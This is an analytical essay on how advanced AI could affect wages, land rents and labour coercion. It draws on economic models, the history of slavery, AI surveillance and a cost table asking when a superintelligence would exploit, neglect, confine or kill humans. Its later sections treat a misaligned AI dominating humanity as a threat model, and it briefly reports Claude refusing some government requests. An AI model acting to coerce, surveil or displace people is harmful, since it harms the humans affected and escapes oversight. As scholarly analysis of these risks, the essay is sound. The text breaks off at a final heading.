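Whether a wage of $2 is a disaster depends on what $2 buys, and cheap computing should make many goods cheap. The economist Pascual Restrepo works through the effects on both wages and prices in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The paper assumes that enough computing can do any economically valuable work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. This work includes care and physical labor, with machines and energy counted as part of the computing. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but perhaps not to one that is available at any hour and brings the abilities of a team of experts to one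 case.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price rises out of control. Likely examples are food, energy, science and logistics. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the courts.

In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Restrepo explains why AI wouldn't leave any bottleneck entirely to people, even though Ricardo's argument seems to suggest that it should leave at least one. If only people grew food and AI did everything else, the output of everything else would multiply year after year while the harvest stayed the same, until a little more food was worth an enormous amount of anything else. It would then make sense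 to move some computing into farming.

Once computers do some of the work in every bottleneck job, a person in such a job is worth the computing their work saves. Restrepo writes the wage as A × CEU, where CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing needed to copy the person's most demanding skill and A is what one unit of computing adds to output. Supplementary work that stays with people pays less than A × CEU, because at a higher wage it would be worth automating.

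Wages therefore stop rising with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the computers in the world could eventually perform 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, eight billion brains would perform only about 10^28. Nearly all income would go to the owners of computing. If half of humanity stopped working, output would barely change, so a strike would help people about as little as it helped the nine in the ten-machine economy after the robots arrived.

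Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. The move couldn't raise total output, because a competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most to it. The workers must therefore add at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it, and their wages equal what they add.

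Restrepo points out that this depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce things. The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because the economy Restrepo starts from has no computers or other machines. Real workers earn much of their pay because machines such as tractors and lorries need drivers.

### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) split all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they require, and assume that an economy needs some of every task. Each year computers can do slightly harder tasks. Automation pushes people out of tasks, which lowers wages. It also encourages investment in machines, which makes the people who do the remaining tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether tasks are automated faster than machines accumulate.

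Wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks and machines take them over slowly enough. But if computers will be able to do even the hardest task that people do, wages eventually fall to what a machine earns for the same work, however much people save.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over about 1% of the remaining tasks a year, with some always left | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
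| Full automation in 20 years | Every task by year 20 | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Every task by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |
| Business as usual with a fixed resource | As in the first row, but a tenth of income goes to something like land | Peak after about 10 years; labour stops being scarce after about 25 |

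With the parameter values Korinek and Suh use, the "collapse" takes a worker's wage from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. In their model, a worker with no machines would also earn exactly 0.5. So the two papers are more compatible than their summaries suggest. Restrepo shows that wages can't fall below what people could make unaided, and Korinek and Suh show how far that is below what people earn now.

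A third of the average wage in a rich country is still well above what a person needs to survive. Wages would fall below that level only if something people need became scarce.

### Competing for land and energy

The last row of the table is the worrying one, because machines in that scenario never learn to do everything and wages fall anyway. Once machines can replace people in the next task to be automated, Korinek and Suh's formula for output with a fixed resource is

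Y = A × X^0.9 × M^0.1.

X is all the labour that people and machines do together, M is the fixed supply of land or minerals, and A is the level of technology. In this formula, the wage falls in proportion to X^0.1 and the rent on land rises in proportion to X^0.9. If machines multiplied total labour by 1,000, the wage would halve, the rent would rise about 500-fold, and an hour's pay would rent a thousandth as much land. Better technology raises the wage and the rent by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how much land an hour's pay can rent, but it does help if it lets people grow their food on less land.

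Korinek had earlier made a similar argument with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. As the Darden School of Business, where Korinek teaches, explains it, people and machines both use resources to keep working, food for people and electricity for machines. At first they hardly compete, because machines need silicon and people don't. But machines keep getting better at turning resources into output and into more machines, while a human body needs about as many calories as ever. In time the machines can outbid people for land and energy, and most people fall below subsistence. Korinek thinks that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. It could come about without theft or violence, through people having fewer children because they couldn't afford them.

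A rough calculation suggests that AI systems could outbid people for farmland. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would supply about 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about a dozen of today's AI chips. To keep getting food from that land, a person would have to own it or be worth more to the landowner than a dozen chips. The competition is milder for now because much of the world's land is poor for farming but good for solar panels.

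In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) notes that average wages have so far risen alongside automation, but argues that AGI could break this pattern. In the later essay *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect wages to collapse, but they expect most people to be much better off because people also earn income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, is trying to automate work, so they have a stake in this optimistic view. Their optimism also depends on what people own rather than on what their work is worth.

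### Horses

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) compares human workers with horses. Comparative advantage ensures that there is some price at which both sides gain from trade, but that price can get worse for one of them every year. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some jobs, but engines have made most of horses' work worth very little.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960. The animals could pull as well as before, but a tractor did the work for less than the price of their feed, so farmers stopped replacing them. Growing that feed had taken up around a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could now use for something else. The number of horses has since recovered somewhat, mainly because people enjoy riding them.

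Horses couldn't own land, vote, or learn to drive tractors. People can, so the comparison with horses is most useful as a warning about wages. It shows that a worker can keep a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. It is much less informative about people who have some other claim on resources.

### Why people don't trade with ants

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or keeping other insects off crops. People can't get these services by force. They can only kill the ants and take their crumbs. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace thinks they are wrong about the reason.

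Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace rounds this up to $5, since the ants would want more than subsistence to give up foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the ants could manage them. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. The numbers are guesses, but they suggest the ants would be much cheaper.

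People and ants would both gain from a deal as simple as "leave the house and we won't poison you." It doesn't happen because nobody can explain it to the ants, who may not be able to remember an agreement anyway. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle won't apply to them.

Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, and that at some point there won't be many things people can do that AI can't. People may then be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us if ants could talk. Grace adds that AI may become very powerful before it can do everything people do, and that if the situation turns out like ours with ants, people might keep some niches for a while. That seems plausible, but it only bears on how long human work would stay useful to AI.

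Critics of the essay point to domesticated animals. People can tell dogs what they want and reward them for doing it, but still don't trade with them. A film dog may earn its trainer a fortune and get biscuits in return. When wolves wouldn't do what people wanted, people bred them into dogs rather than offering them better terms. When an animal stayed uncooperative, people found another that would do the job, as when they replaced wild asses with horses.

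Grace's essay is about why a stronger party would deal with a weaker one at all, and the example of dogs shows that it can do so without paying. Dogs were useful enough to be fed, but they got no wages because their owners could easily control them and even change what they wanted. Dogs might have gotten better terms if they could understand more than simple instructions. People are harder to manage than dogs, since they can agree to do something and then do it badly. But whether a superintelligence would find people hard to manage is a separate question from whether their work is useful.

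### What people could still sell

Korinek lists eight reasons why people might still have work after machines can do everything, and regards four of them as temporary: machines take time to build and spread, some know-how isn't written down, customers distrust machines, and the law reserves certain jobs for humans. The other four come from people themselves, who want real human contact, enjoy watching human performers, have religions that call for human clergy, and are the only ones who can judge whether an AI is doing what people want. Korinek expects even these to weaken with time.

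For each kind of work, it matters who the customer is. Physical work is the clearest case of work that an AI system itself might pay for. Salib and Goldstein note that people are still far better than machines at most jobs that involve handling awkward objects, such as folding laundry, though they don't expect this to last very long. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, jobs move from cognitive occupations to all others, where wages grow faster than they would without AI. In the most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would otherwise have been.

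Humans' legal standing could also be useful to a misaligned system. If only a human can be a company officer or a judge, the system may need a human to sign for it. Korinek expects doctors and lawyers to become a "human veneer" who pass on an AI's advice, knowing that their own judgment would often make it worse. Such jobs would pay only as long as the law requires them and the AI has to obey the law.

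The value of checking AI systems' work is harder to judge. Some economists expect it to become the scarce skill once everything else is cheap. People who use AI will want somebody to check whether it did what they asked. A misaligned system wouldn't pay for that, because it isn't trying to do what they asked. It might pay people to check facts about the physical world, but only where it had no better sensors.

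Mainly other humans would prefer a human's service to a machine's. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Their model assumes a single representative household that owns the machines and does the work, so the customers always have money. If a few people owned the machines, demand for human waiters and musicians would depend on how many those few wanted. If AI systems owned the machines, there might be no demand. Salib and Goldstein speculate that systems trained on human writing could come to prefer that humans do certain things, but nobody knows whether they would.

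People could also keep working for each other. Salib and Goldstein expect a human economy to continue alongside the one that AI systems run, because if AI's time were very valuable, people couldn't afford to hire it for many jobs. This human economy wouldn't depend on demand from AI systems, but it would need land, energy and materials, which people would have to hold on to, or keep buying at the prices AI systems were willing to pay.

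### The labour market in late 2026

The overall figures show no collapse in employment so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on the companies' own explanations, and a firm cutting staff for other reasons may prefer to cite AI.

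Low unemployment is weak evidence that human work is keeping its value. In Restrepo's model and in Korinek and Suh's, everyone who wants a job has one throughout, and the harm to workers comes through lower wages. Unemployment would rise mainly where something, such as a minimum wage, kept pay from falling to the cap.

There is better evidence that automation has been good for wages so far. The average wage equals labour's share of output times output per worker, so it can rise while the share falls. If the share drops from 60% to 58% and output per worker rises from 100 to 110, the average wage goes from 60 to about 64. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise average wages in the United States and the eleven other rich countries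 they studied.

Their data end in 2021 at the latest, and they assume competitive markets. Korinek and Suh also find that automation first raises wages and lowers them only later, so the two results don't conflict. Wages in a country can be rising without anyone knowing how close they are to their peak.

AI research is being automated faster than work in the rest of the labour market. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. In Restrepo's terms this is bottleneck work, and it also makes AI cheaper at everything else. A company's rating of its own product is weak evidence for the exact share, but generous ratings alone can't easily explain such a steep rise.

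In Restrepo's model, how suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If AI can do a job but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually, people move to the remaining tasks, and total wages rise. If chips are plentiful but AI lacks the skill, firms automate each task as soon as a system learns it. Employment in that task drops at once, and the wages of the people who did it can jump up or down. If it was the last task in their occupation, their wages are certain to fall, because they have no other task to move to. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the strongest agents at the same time, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. The upper figure for the strongest agents is about the size of the American labour force, and agents can work around the clock. By Restrepo's figures, though,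 all the world's computers could match at most 100,000 human brains. Either an agent can do a person's job with far less computing than a brain uses, in which case the cap on wages is already low for any job it can do, or the agents in Epoch AI's count still do much less than a person.

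## What does it cost to control people, and how does AI change that?

Whoever wants people's work can pay for it or force them to do it. Thompson's games mostly leave out force, which requires someone to watch the workers, punish them, stop them from leaving and put down revolts. The cost of this control, along with the level of wages, helps explain why some ruling groups kept slaves or serfs and others hired workers.

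### When owning people pays

Russian peasants could leave their landlords before 1550, and a hundred years later they were serfs. The economist Evsey Domar (1969) argues in *The Causes of Slavery* that a shortage of labour caused this. Moscow was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, expecting them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But land was plentiful, and many peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. Landlords had to compete for those who remained, so they kept little of what the peasants produced. To support its soldiers, the state gradually took away the peasants' right to move. A landlord could then take everything above what a peasant needed to live.

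Domar argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. Where land is scarce, its owners can live on rent without owning people. When a large population pushes wages down to subsistence, owning people "becomes pointless", because a free worker costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble.

Domar compares what an owner saves on wages with what the owner loses because slaves produce less. In this made-up example, a free worker produces 10 units, while a slave produces 7 and needs 3 for upkeep. The last row adds the cost of control, which Domar leaves out.

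| Owner's profit per worker | Free wage of 8 | Free wage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired worker | 2 | 6 |
| Slave, if control costs nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Slave, if control costs 3 | 1 | 1 |

When wages are high, whether slavery is profitable depends on the cost of control, but when wages are low, hiring is better even if control is free. If constant surveillance also made slaves as productive as free workers, an owner would gain exactly the difference between the wage and the slave's upkeep, which disappears as wages fall to subsistence. So cheap AI surveillance would make forced labour more attractive mainly while human work is still well paid.

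The Black Death is a problem for Domar's hypothesis because it made labour scarce in England without bringing serfdom back. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* reports the historians' objection that scarcity helped peasants, because they could leave for vacant holdings. Domar recognised the problem and suggested that English landowners were divided, with those who had lost the most peasants wanting people to be free to move because they hoped to attract some. Rival ASIs that were short of human workers would be in a similar position, since bondage would require them to return each other's runaways.

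### How much force an employer buys

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model an employer who can spend money to make refusing a job worse for a worker. They call this spending "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and strikebreakers. If the worker's outside option is worth ū and the employer buys g units of force, refusing leaves the worker with ū − g, so the employer only has to offer a deal as good as that.

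The employer pays a wage if the work succeeds and can punish the worker if it fails. The worker chooses how much effort to make. Effort, a, is the probability of success, and the employer sees the result but not the effort. Each extra unit of force lets the employer cut the wage for a success by one unit. Since the employer pays that wage only when the worker succeeds, the average saving is a. The employer therefore keeps buying force until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

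ηχ′(g) = a.

Here χ′(g) is the extra force spending that one more unit requires, and η measures how expensive force is in general, which depends on things like whether slavery is legal. If the next unit costs 0.6, it is worth buying for a worker who succeeds eight times in ten, but not for one who succeeds half the time. Employers who want more effort therefore use more force.

In the model, an employer uses less force on workers who have somewhere better to go. These workers need higher pay for each success, so it is less profitable to get a lot of effort out of them. The employer settles for less effort and pays the wage less often, so it gains less from using force to lower the wage. Greater demand for what the workers make leads the employer to use more force. Each success is worth more, so the employer wants more effort and uses force to keep down the pay needed to get it.

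A shortage of workers can therefore either increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of what they produce, as Domar's account requires, but also what they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the great falls in population, the better alternatives mattered more in western Europe, where peasants could escape to towns. In eastern Europe the higher price of crops probably mattered more, and serfdom spread.

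AI could change all of these quantities, though probably at different times. It makes force cheaper and worsens workers' outside options by lowering wages in other jobs. Both lead to more coercion. Once machines can do the job, employers need the worker less and have less reason to use coercion. But Korinek and Suh found that automation can at first make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If most other jobs had gone but robots couldn't yet do a miner's work, the miner would be in great demand and have few alternatives. By this model of coercion, such people would face the most force.

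The result about outside options also assumes that the employer can't observe effort. If surveillance were good enough for the employer to dictate effort, the wage would be certain, and each unit of force would save a full unit of wages. The employer would buy force until ηχ′(g) = 1, which is more than before. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that coercion would then not depend on the worker's outside option, and that nobody would be punished under perfect monitoring because the threat would be enough. A perfectly monitored workforce could therefore look peaceful from outside while being heavily coerced.

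### The considerate slave-owner

An ASI that enslaved people would be what Thompson calls a "rational slave-owner", and would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could take from them over time. Thompson thinks the ASI's self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty, since torture makes people less productive.

Whether pain makes people less productive depends on the task. Stefano Fenoaltea, in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. The threat of pain can make people dig faster, and an overseer can easily see who has slowed down. The same threat works badly on a craftsman or a nurse, because frightened people make mistakes and resentful ones can do damage that is hard to trace. Owners therefore tended to reward careful work, including with the prospect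 of freedom. On American plantations, the National Humanities Center describes gangs working in lockstep at simple tasks, under a driver who carried a whip.

So Thompson's claim looks stronger for people who repair an ASI's servers than for people who dig its zinc. Surveillance could make some careful work easier to coerce. If cameras and sensors caught every badly tightened bolt, an owner could punish carelessness as easily as slowness, although fear would still make workers' hands less steady.

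An owner's interest in a slave's health also depends on what a replacement costs. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, more slaves died than were born for most of the slave era, and planters bought replacements from Africa. In the United States, where imports were fewer and became illegal in 1808, the slave population grew through births. An ASI would have some reason to look after its workers, because people take many years to raise. But if it needed ten million workers and there were eight billion people, it could replace anyone who became unable to work.

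Education is the least convincing item on Thompson's list. Literate slaves could have done more kinds of work, but several Southern states made it illegal to teach slaves to read because slaveholders feared revolts and escapes. Slaves also have reasons to hide what they can do. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer uses more force on more productive workers, so people invest too little in skills that are useful to their current employer and too much in skills that would help them elsewhere.

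Factory farming shows that animals can be highly productive while living in very poor conditions. A hen on an egg farm lays close to 300 eggs a year, while her wild ancestors laid perhaps a dozen. A standard American battery cage gives her 67 square inches, less than a sheet of letter paper. The farmer wants a productive flock, but makes money from the shed as a whole. If four hens in a cage lay 290 eggs each and five lay 270 each, the fifth hen adds 190 eggs even though crowding harms all five. Almost all of this suffering occurs because it is profitable, so a guarantee against gratuitous cruelty would not prevent it.

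People can strike, hide their abilities and sabotage their workplace, and hens can't, so an ASI would probably treat people better than we treat hens where it needed their judgment or goodwill. But better treatment might not give them good lives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that coerced workers may earn nearly as much as free ones and still be much worse off, because the employer makes them work harder. They also find that better-run businesses use more force, since each success is worth more to them. By that logic, an ASI that was very good at organising human work would be a harsh employer.

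### Watching, punishing and guarding

Bowles and Jayadev, two economists who study inequality, call the people who do the work of controlling others "guard labour". According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, they wrote in 2014 that its share of the American labour force had risen fivefold since 1890. They also found that the United States had the highest share among advanced industrial countries and that more unequal countries tended to have more guards. A wider count, which adds groups such as workplace supervisors, came to roughly one person in four. The correlation with inequality doesn't show which causes which, and many guards protect people who are glad to have them. Still, controlling people took a great deal of human work before AI could do much of it.

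Surveillance used to take more people than any other part of controlling a population. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants for a population of 16 million, and still couldn't read everything it collected. A language model can read that much text. A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Some small models already cost 10 cents per million tokens, and at that price, reading everything one person says would cost less than a dollar a year. Microphones and transcription would add to this, but no human could listen for anywhere near that price.

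*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Governments still spend heavily on equipment. A March 2026 study, reported in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. Nigeria spent over $470 million of that, about $2 per Nigerian. The tools are also getting easier to build. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media monitoring tool. They had also asked it to draft promotional material about sending the tool's results to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests abroad.

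Punishing people already costs little if the punisher controls something they need. Software can block a bank card, cancel a travel permit or cut a worker's shifts within seconds, for a hundred thousand people as easily as for one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that punishment costs the employer nothing. That assumption was too simple when punishment meant prisons and whips, but it may soon be close to the truth. Knowing whom to punish is harder, so cheaper surveillance makes punishment more useful too. Governments also want to act before anything has happened. A lecturer in Lagos has urged Nigeria to adopt an AI system that would "spot early signs of unrest", according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13*.

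Guarding people means stopping escape and revolt. Large slave systems needed a strong state to catch runaways and put down rebellions, as *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* explains. Face-recognition cameras make it hard to run away and live under another name, and drones can carry them where no patrol goes. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* mentions reports that the Israeli army uses face recognition at checkpoints and on drone footage. Automation is much further along in identifying people than in physically stopping them, which still mostly takes human guards. Armed robots and drones would reduce the need for them.

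### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether such systems prevent protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied China during the 2010s, before police could use modern language models. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, the paper combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts. It found that local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

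Unrest leads police to buy the software, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead compared what happened in different prefectures when the weather made people more likely to gather and protest. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. Software bought by other parts of the local government made no such difference, so the result doesn't just reflect some prefectures being richer or more modern. Police forces with more facial recognition also hired fewer staff afterwards, and a larger share of those hires were for skilled desk jobs.

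The list of unrest comes from news reports, and police who are better at finding organisers may also be better at keeping incidents out of the news. The comparison with other government software can't rule that out. Beraja and colleagues also say their results don't mean that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

They also found that two years after winning its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression can therefore help fund better and cheaper tools for it, some of which go to other countries.

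Newer studies mostly describe what surveillance technology governments have bought and how they use it, and few measure whether it changes how people behave. Democracies use it too. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reports that during recent mass protests by young people in India, police scanned crowds from vans with 360-degree cameras and checked faces against their databases. Activists are contesting this in two court cases, one in the Delhi High Court.

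### Enforcers who can refuse

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army chief told Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina that soldiers wouldn't enforce a curfew by shooting at protesters, and she fled the country. Rulers try to prevent such refusals by paying their guards well, choosing them from loyal groups and having others watch them. All of that is expensive, and it means a ruler has to keep at least some people content.

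Machines that obey every order would remove this limit, a central worry of people who write about AI-enabled coups. Whether AI systems will obey every order depends on who designs them. That question led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026.

Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic refused, arguing that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets without a human involved and that mass surveillance threatens people's rights. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

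In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports. The law behind that designation defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage a government system. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a law covering anyone who could deny or disrupt the technology's operation, so the majority didn't need to find bad motives. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft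 Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" in the statute. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

According to PJ Media, the record in the appeal includes occasions when Claude refused government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Nothing in these reports suggests that the Pentagon had asked Claude to help repress anyone. Military planners have ordinary reasons to want equipment that works when they need it, and the majority worried about "overly constrained" models shutting down in the middle of an operation. But the same unpredictability in soldiers has stopped some rulers from shooting at crowds.

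Refusal by software is also less dependable than refusal by soldiers. A government that dislikes one company's restrictions can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon began to do, but an army that won't fire is much harder to replace quickly. And the restrictions are only as trustworthy as the company that sets them. A company able to make its model refuse unlawful orders could also make it refuse lawful ones that hurt the company, and governments have reason to fear this.

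An ASI acting for itself might also have trouble controlling its enforcers. Thompson cites a 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip maximiser might not seize all resources because it couldn't control the AIs it would have to send to get them. Copies of itself would probably be easier to trust than specialised systems with goals of their own. Thompson sets this limit aside by assuming the ASI could control whatever it creates.

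### Tools for the people being watched

AI also makes it easier to resist. HRF's newsletter describes efforts to give human rights defenders open-source AI agents and models that run on their own computers, where no company or government can read what they type. A small group with such tools can translate its leaflets, check documents for evidence of abuse and plan a campaign without hiring specialists. People can also use facial recognition to identify police. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, a programmer showed that software could identify riot officers from the parts of their faces that their masks left visible.

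In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, improving people's outside options reduces the force used on them. They cite an estimate of 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide, and note that many were promised good conditions at a plantation or mine and then not allowed to leave. An AI assistant that could check an employer's record, read a contract in the worker's own language or find another job might prevent some of this. It would help much less once the worker had arrived and the employer had taken their phone.

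Facial recognition makes it harder for protesters to hide. *An end to privacy* describes protesters wearing masks and balaclavas in Chile and Argentina, painting their faces in London to confuse the software, and using umbrellas and lasers against cameras in Hong Kong. Experts warn that the face paint may not work on newer systems. The police also need only one clear picture from any camera on a protester's way home, and they can go back through the recordings for months.

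The authorities usually have other advantages too. They own the cameras, the databases and often the telephone network, and they can ban the tools protesters use. Open models help people most with writing, searching and planning, which don't require that infrastructure. Running a model on a private laptop keeps the owner's plans secret only until somebody takes the laptop. So AI may well do more for people trying to expose abuse than for people trying to escape it.

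## When would exploitation give way to neglect or containment?

A stronger party that gives human welfare no weight would compare what people's work brings in with what it costs to pay, feed, watch or confine them. The calculation below does this for one person over one year. The numbers are invented, so only the order of the results matters. The yearly gain to the stronger party is:

- Trade: v − w − r
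- Exploit: v − m − g − r
- Leave alone: −r − d
- Contain: −k − q

The value of the person's work is v, the wage is w, the upkeep is m and the cost of control is g. A person living outside confinement uses land and energy worth r, which the party could otherwise use. A free person who has no dealings with the party causes it trouble worth d, for instance by damaging its equipment. Confining someone costs k, including food and guards, and takes up land worth q. Throughout, r = 10, d = 5, m = 20 and q = 2.

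| What has changed | Trade | Exploit | Leave alone | Contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: v = 100, w = 70, g = 60, k = 40 | **20** | 10 | −15 | −42 |
| Control gets cheaper: g = 10 | 20 | **60** | −15 | −42 |
| Work loses its value: v = 5, w = 20 | −25 | −35 | **−15** | −42 |
| Confinement gets cheaper: k = 8 | −25 | −35 | −15 | **−10** |
| The party values each free person at 10 | −15 | −35 | **−5** | −10 |

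At first, the party hires people because forcing them to work would cost more than paying them. Force becomes the better choice when surveillance cuts the cost of control from 60 to 10, because upkeep and control together then cost less than the wage.

Then machines become able to do the work, and its value falls to 5. The wage falls to bare upkeep, and the party now loses something under every option. It loses least by leaving people alone, so it does that and accepts the trouble and the lost land. If wages had fallen to upkeep while the work was still valuable, the party would have gone back to hiring, as Domar's argument implies.

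In the fourth row, the full cost of confining someone drops from 40 to 8, which is less than a worker's upkeep because the party no longer needs the person to be fit for work. Confinement gets back land and energy worth 8 and avoids trouble worth 5, a total benefit of 13, so the party confines people who are no use to it. Cheap surveillance therefore favours forced labour while people's work is valuable and confinement once it is worthless.

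If land and energy become more valuable, for people in the open and in confinement alike, neglect could give way to confinement even if confinement still costs 40. Confinement becomes the better option once land and energy are worth about 4.4 times as much as at the start. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, rents rose hundreds of times over, so people might not be left alone for long in a fast-growing economy.

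### How much concern would be enough?

If the party values each free person at 10 units a year, it leaves people alone again, as it would at any value above 5. But a value of 10 wouldn't protect people whose work is valuable, as in the second row, where the party gains 40 more by exploiting people than by hiring them. A stronger party that cared about people a little might therefore treat them better after they became useless.

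What the party cares about also matters. If it values people being alive, whether or not they are free, the 10 units count for prisoners too, and it still prefers confinement. A law fining the party 10 units a year for each person it confined would protect people as much as concern for their freedom would, as long as somebody could collect the fine.

### What the sketch leaves out

The table's biggest omission is killing. Once people's work is worth little, every option loses something, so a party with no concern for people would do best if there were none. If killing a person had a one-time cost of c, and the party could otherwise invest that money at 5% a year, the cost would equal c/20 a year. Killing would beat the cheap confinement in the fourth row if c were below 200. A fight that people had some chance of winning could cost far more than that.

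The sketch also leaves out one-off gains, such as the total theft in Thompson's games. It treats people as separate and alike, though they differ in skill and can resist together. Resistance that makes people harder to control raises g, which protects them from forced labour, but trouble caused by free people raises d, which makes confinement more attractive.

Finally, the sketch assumes that whoever chooses how to treat people also pays for that treatment. This assumption is often false, and the history of the American frontier shows why that matters.

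### Colonies that wanted labour and colonies that wanted land

European empires wanted different things from the peoples they ruled, so their history gives a rough test of the calculation. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe (2006) gives the best-known account of colonies that wanted land. He argues that such colonies try to dissolve native societies and build a new society on the land they seize. He distinguishes this "logic of elimination" from genocide, though it has sometimes led to genocide. Elimination can also mean assimilation, which he describes in an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?*, as getting rid of natives by converting them into settlers.

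Wright bases his distinction between exploitation and other economic oppression partly on a contrast between South Africa and North America. He points out that white settlers in South Africa came to depend on native people as tenant farmers, farm labourers and later mineworkers. Settlers in North America did not depend on native labour, so they could resort to genocide without losing a workforce.

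South Africa and North America differed in many other ways, including how many settlers came and how badly disease struck. The American South is a better comparison, because one government, and often the same planters, dealt with both kinds of people at once. In the 1830s the United States expelled the Cherokee, Creek, Choctaw and other nations from land that was good for cotton. Planters brought in enslaved people to grow it, and the enslaved population of Alabama and Mississippi more than doubled in ten years.

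Rules about descent followed the same pattern. The child of an enslaved mother was a slave whoever the father was, which gave owners more workers. Officials often required a minimum share of Indian ancestry for someone to count as an Indian, which over generations left fewer people with a claim to land.

What each empire wanted from the same people also made a difference. The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, suggests that the French got on better with Native Americans than the British did because the French were in the fur trade and Native Americans were much better trappers. The British wanted to clear the forest for farms. The French were also far fewer and needed allies against the British, so the fur trade may not fully explain the difference.

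### Buying land and fighting for it

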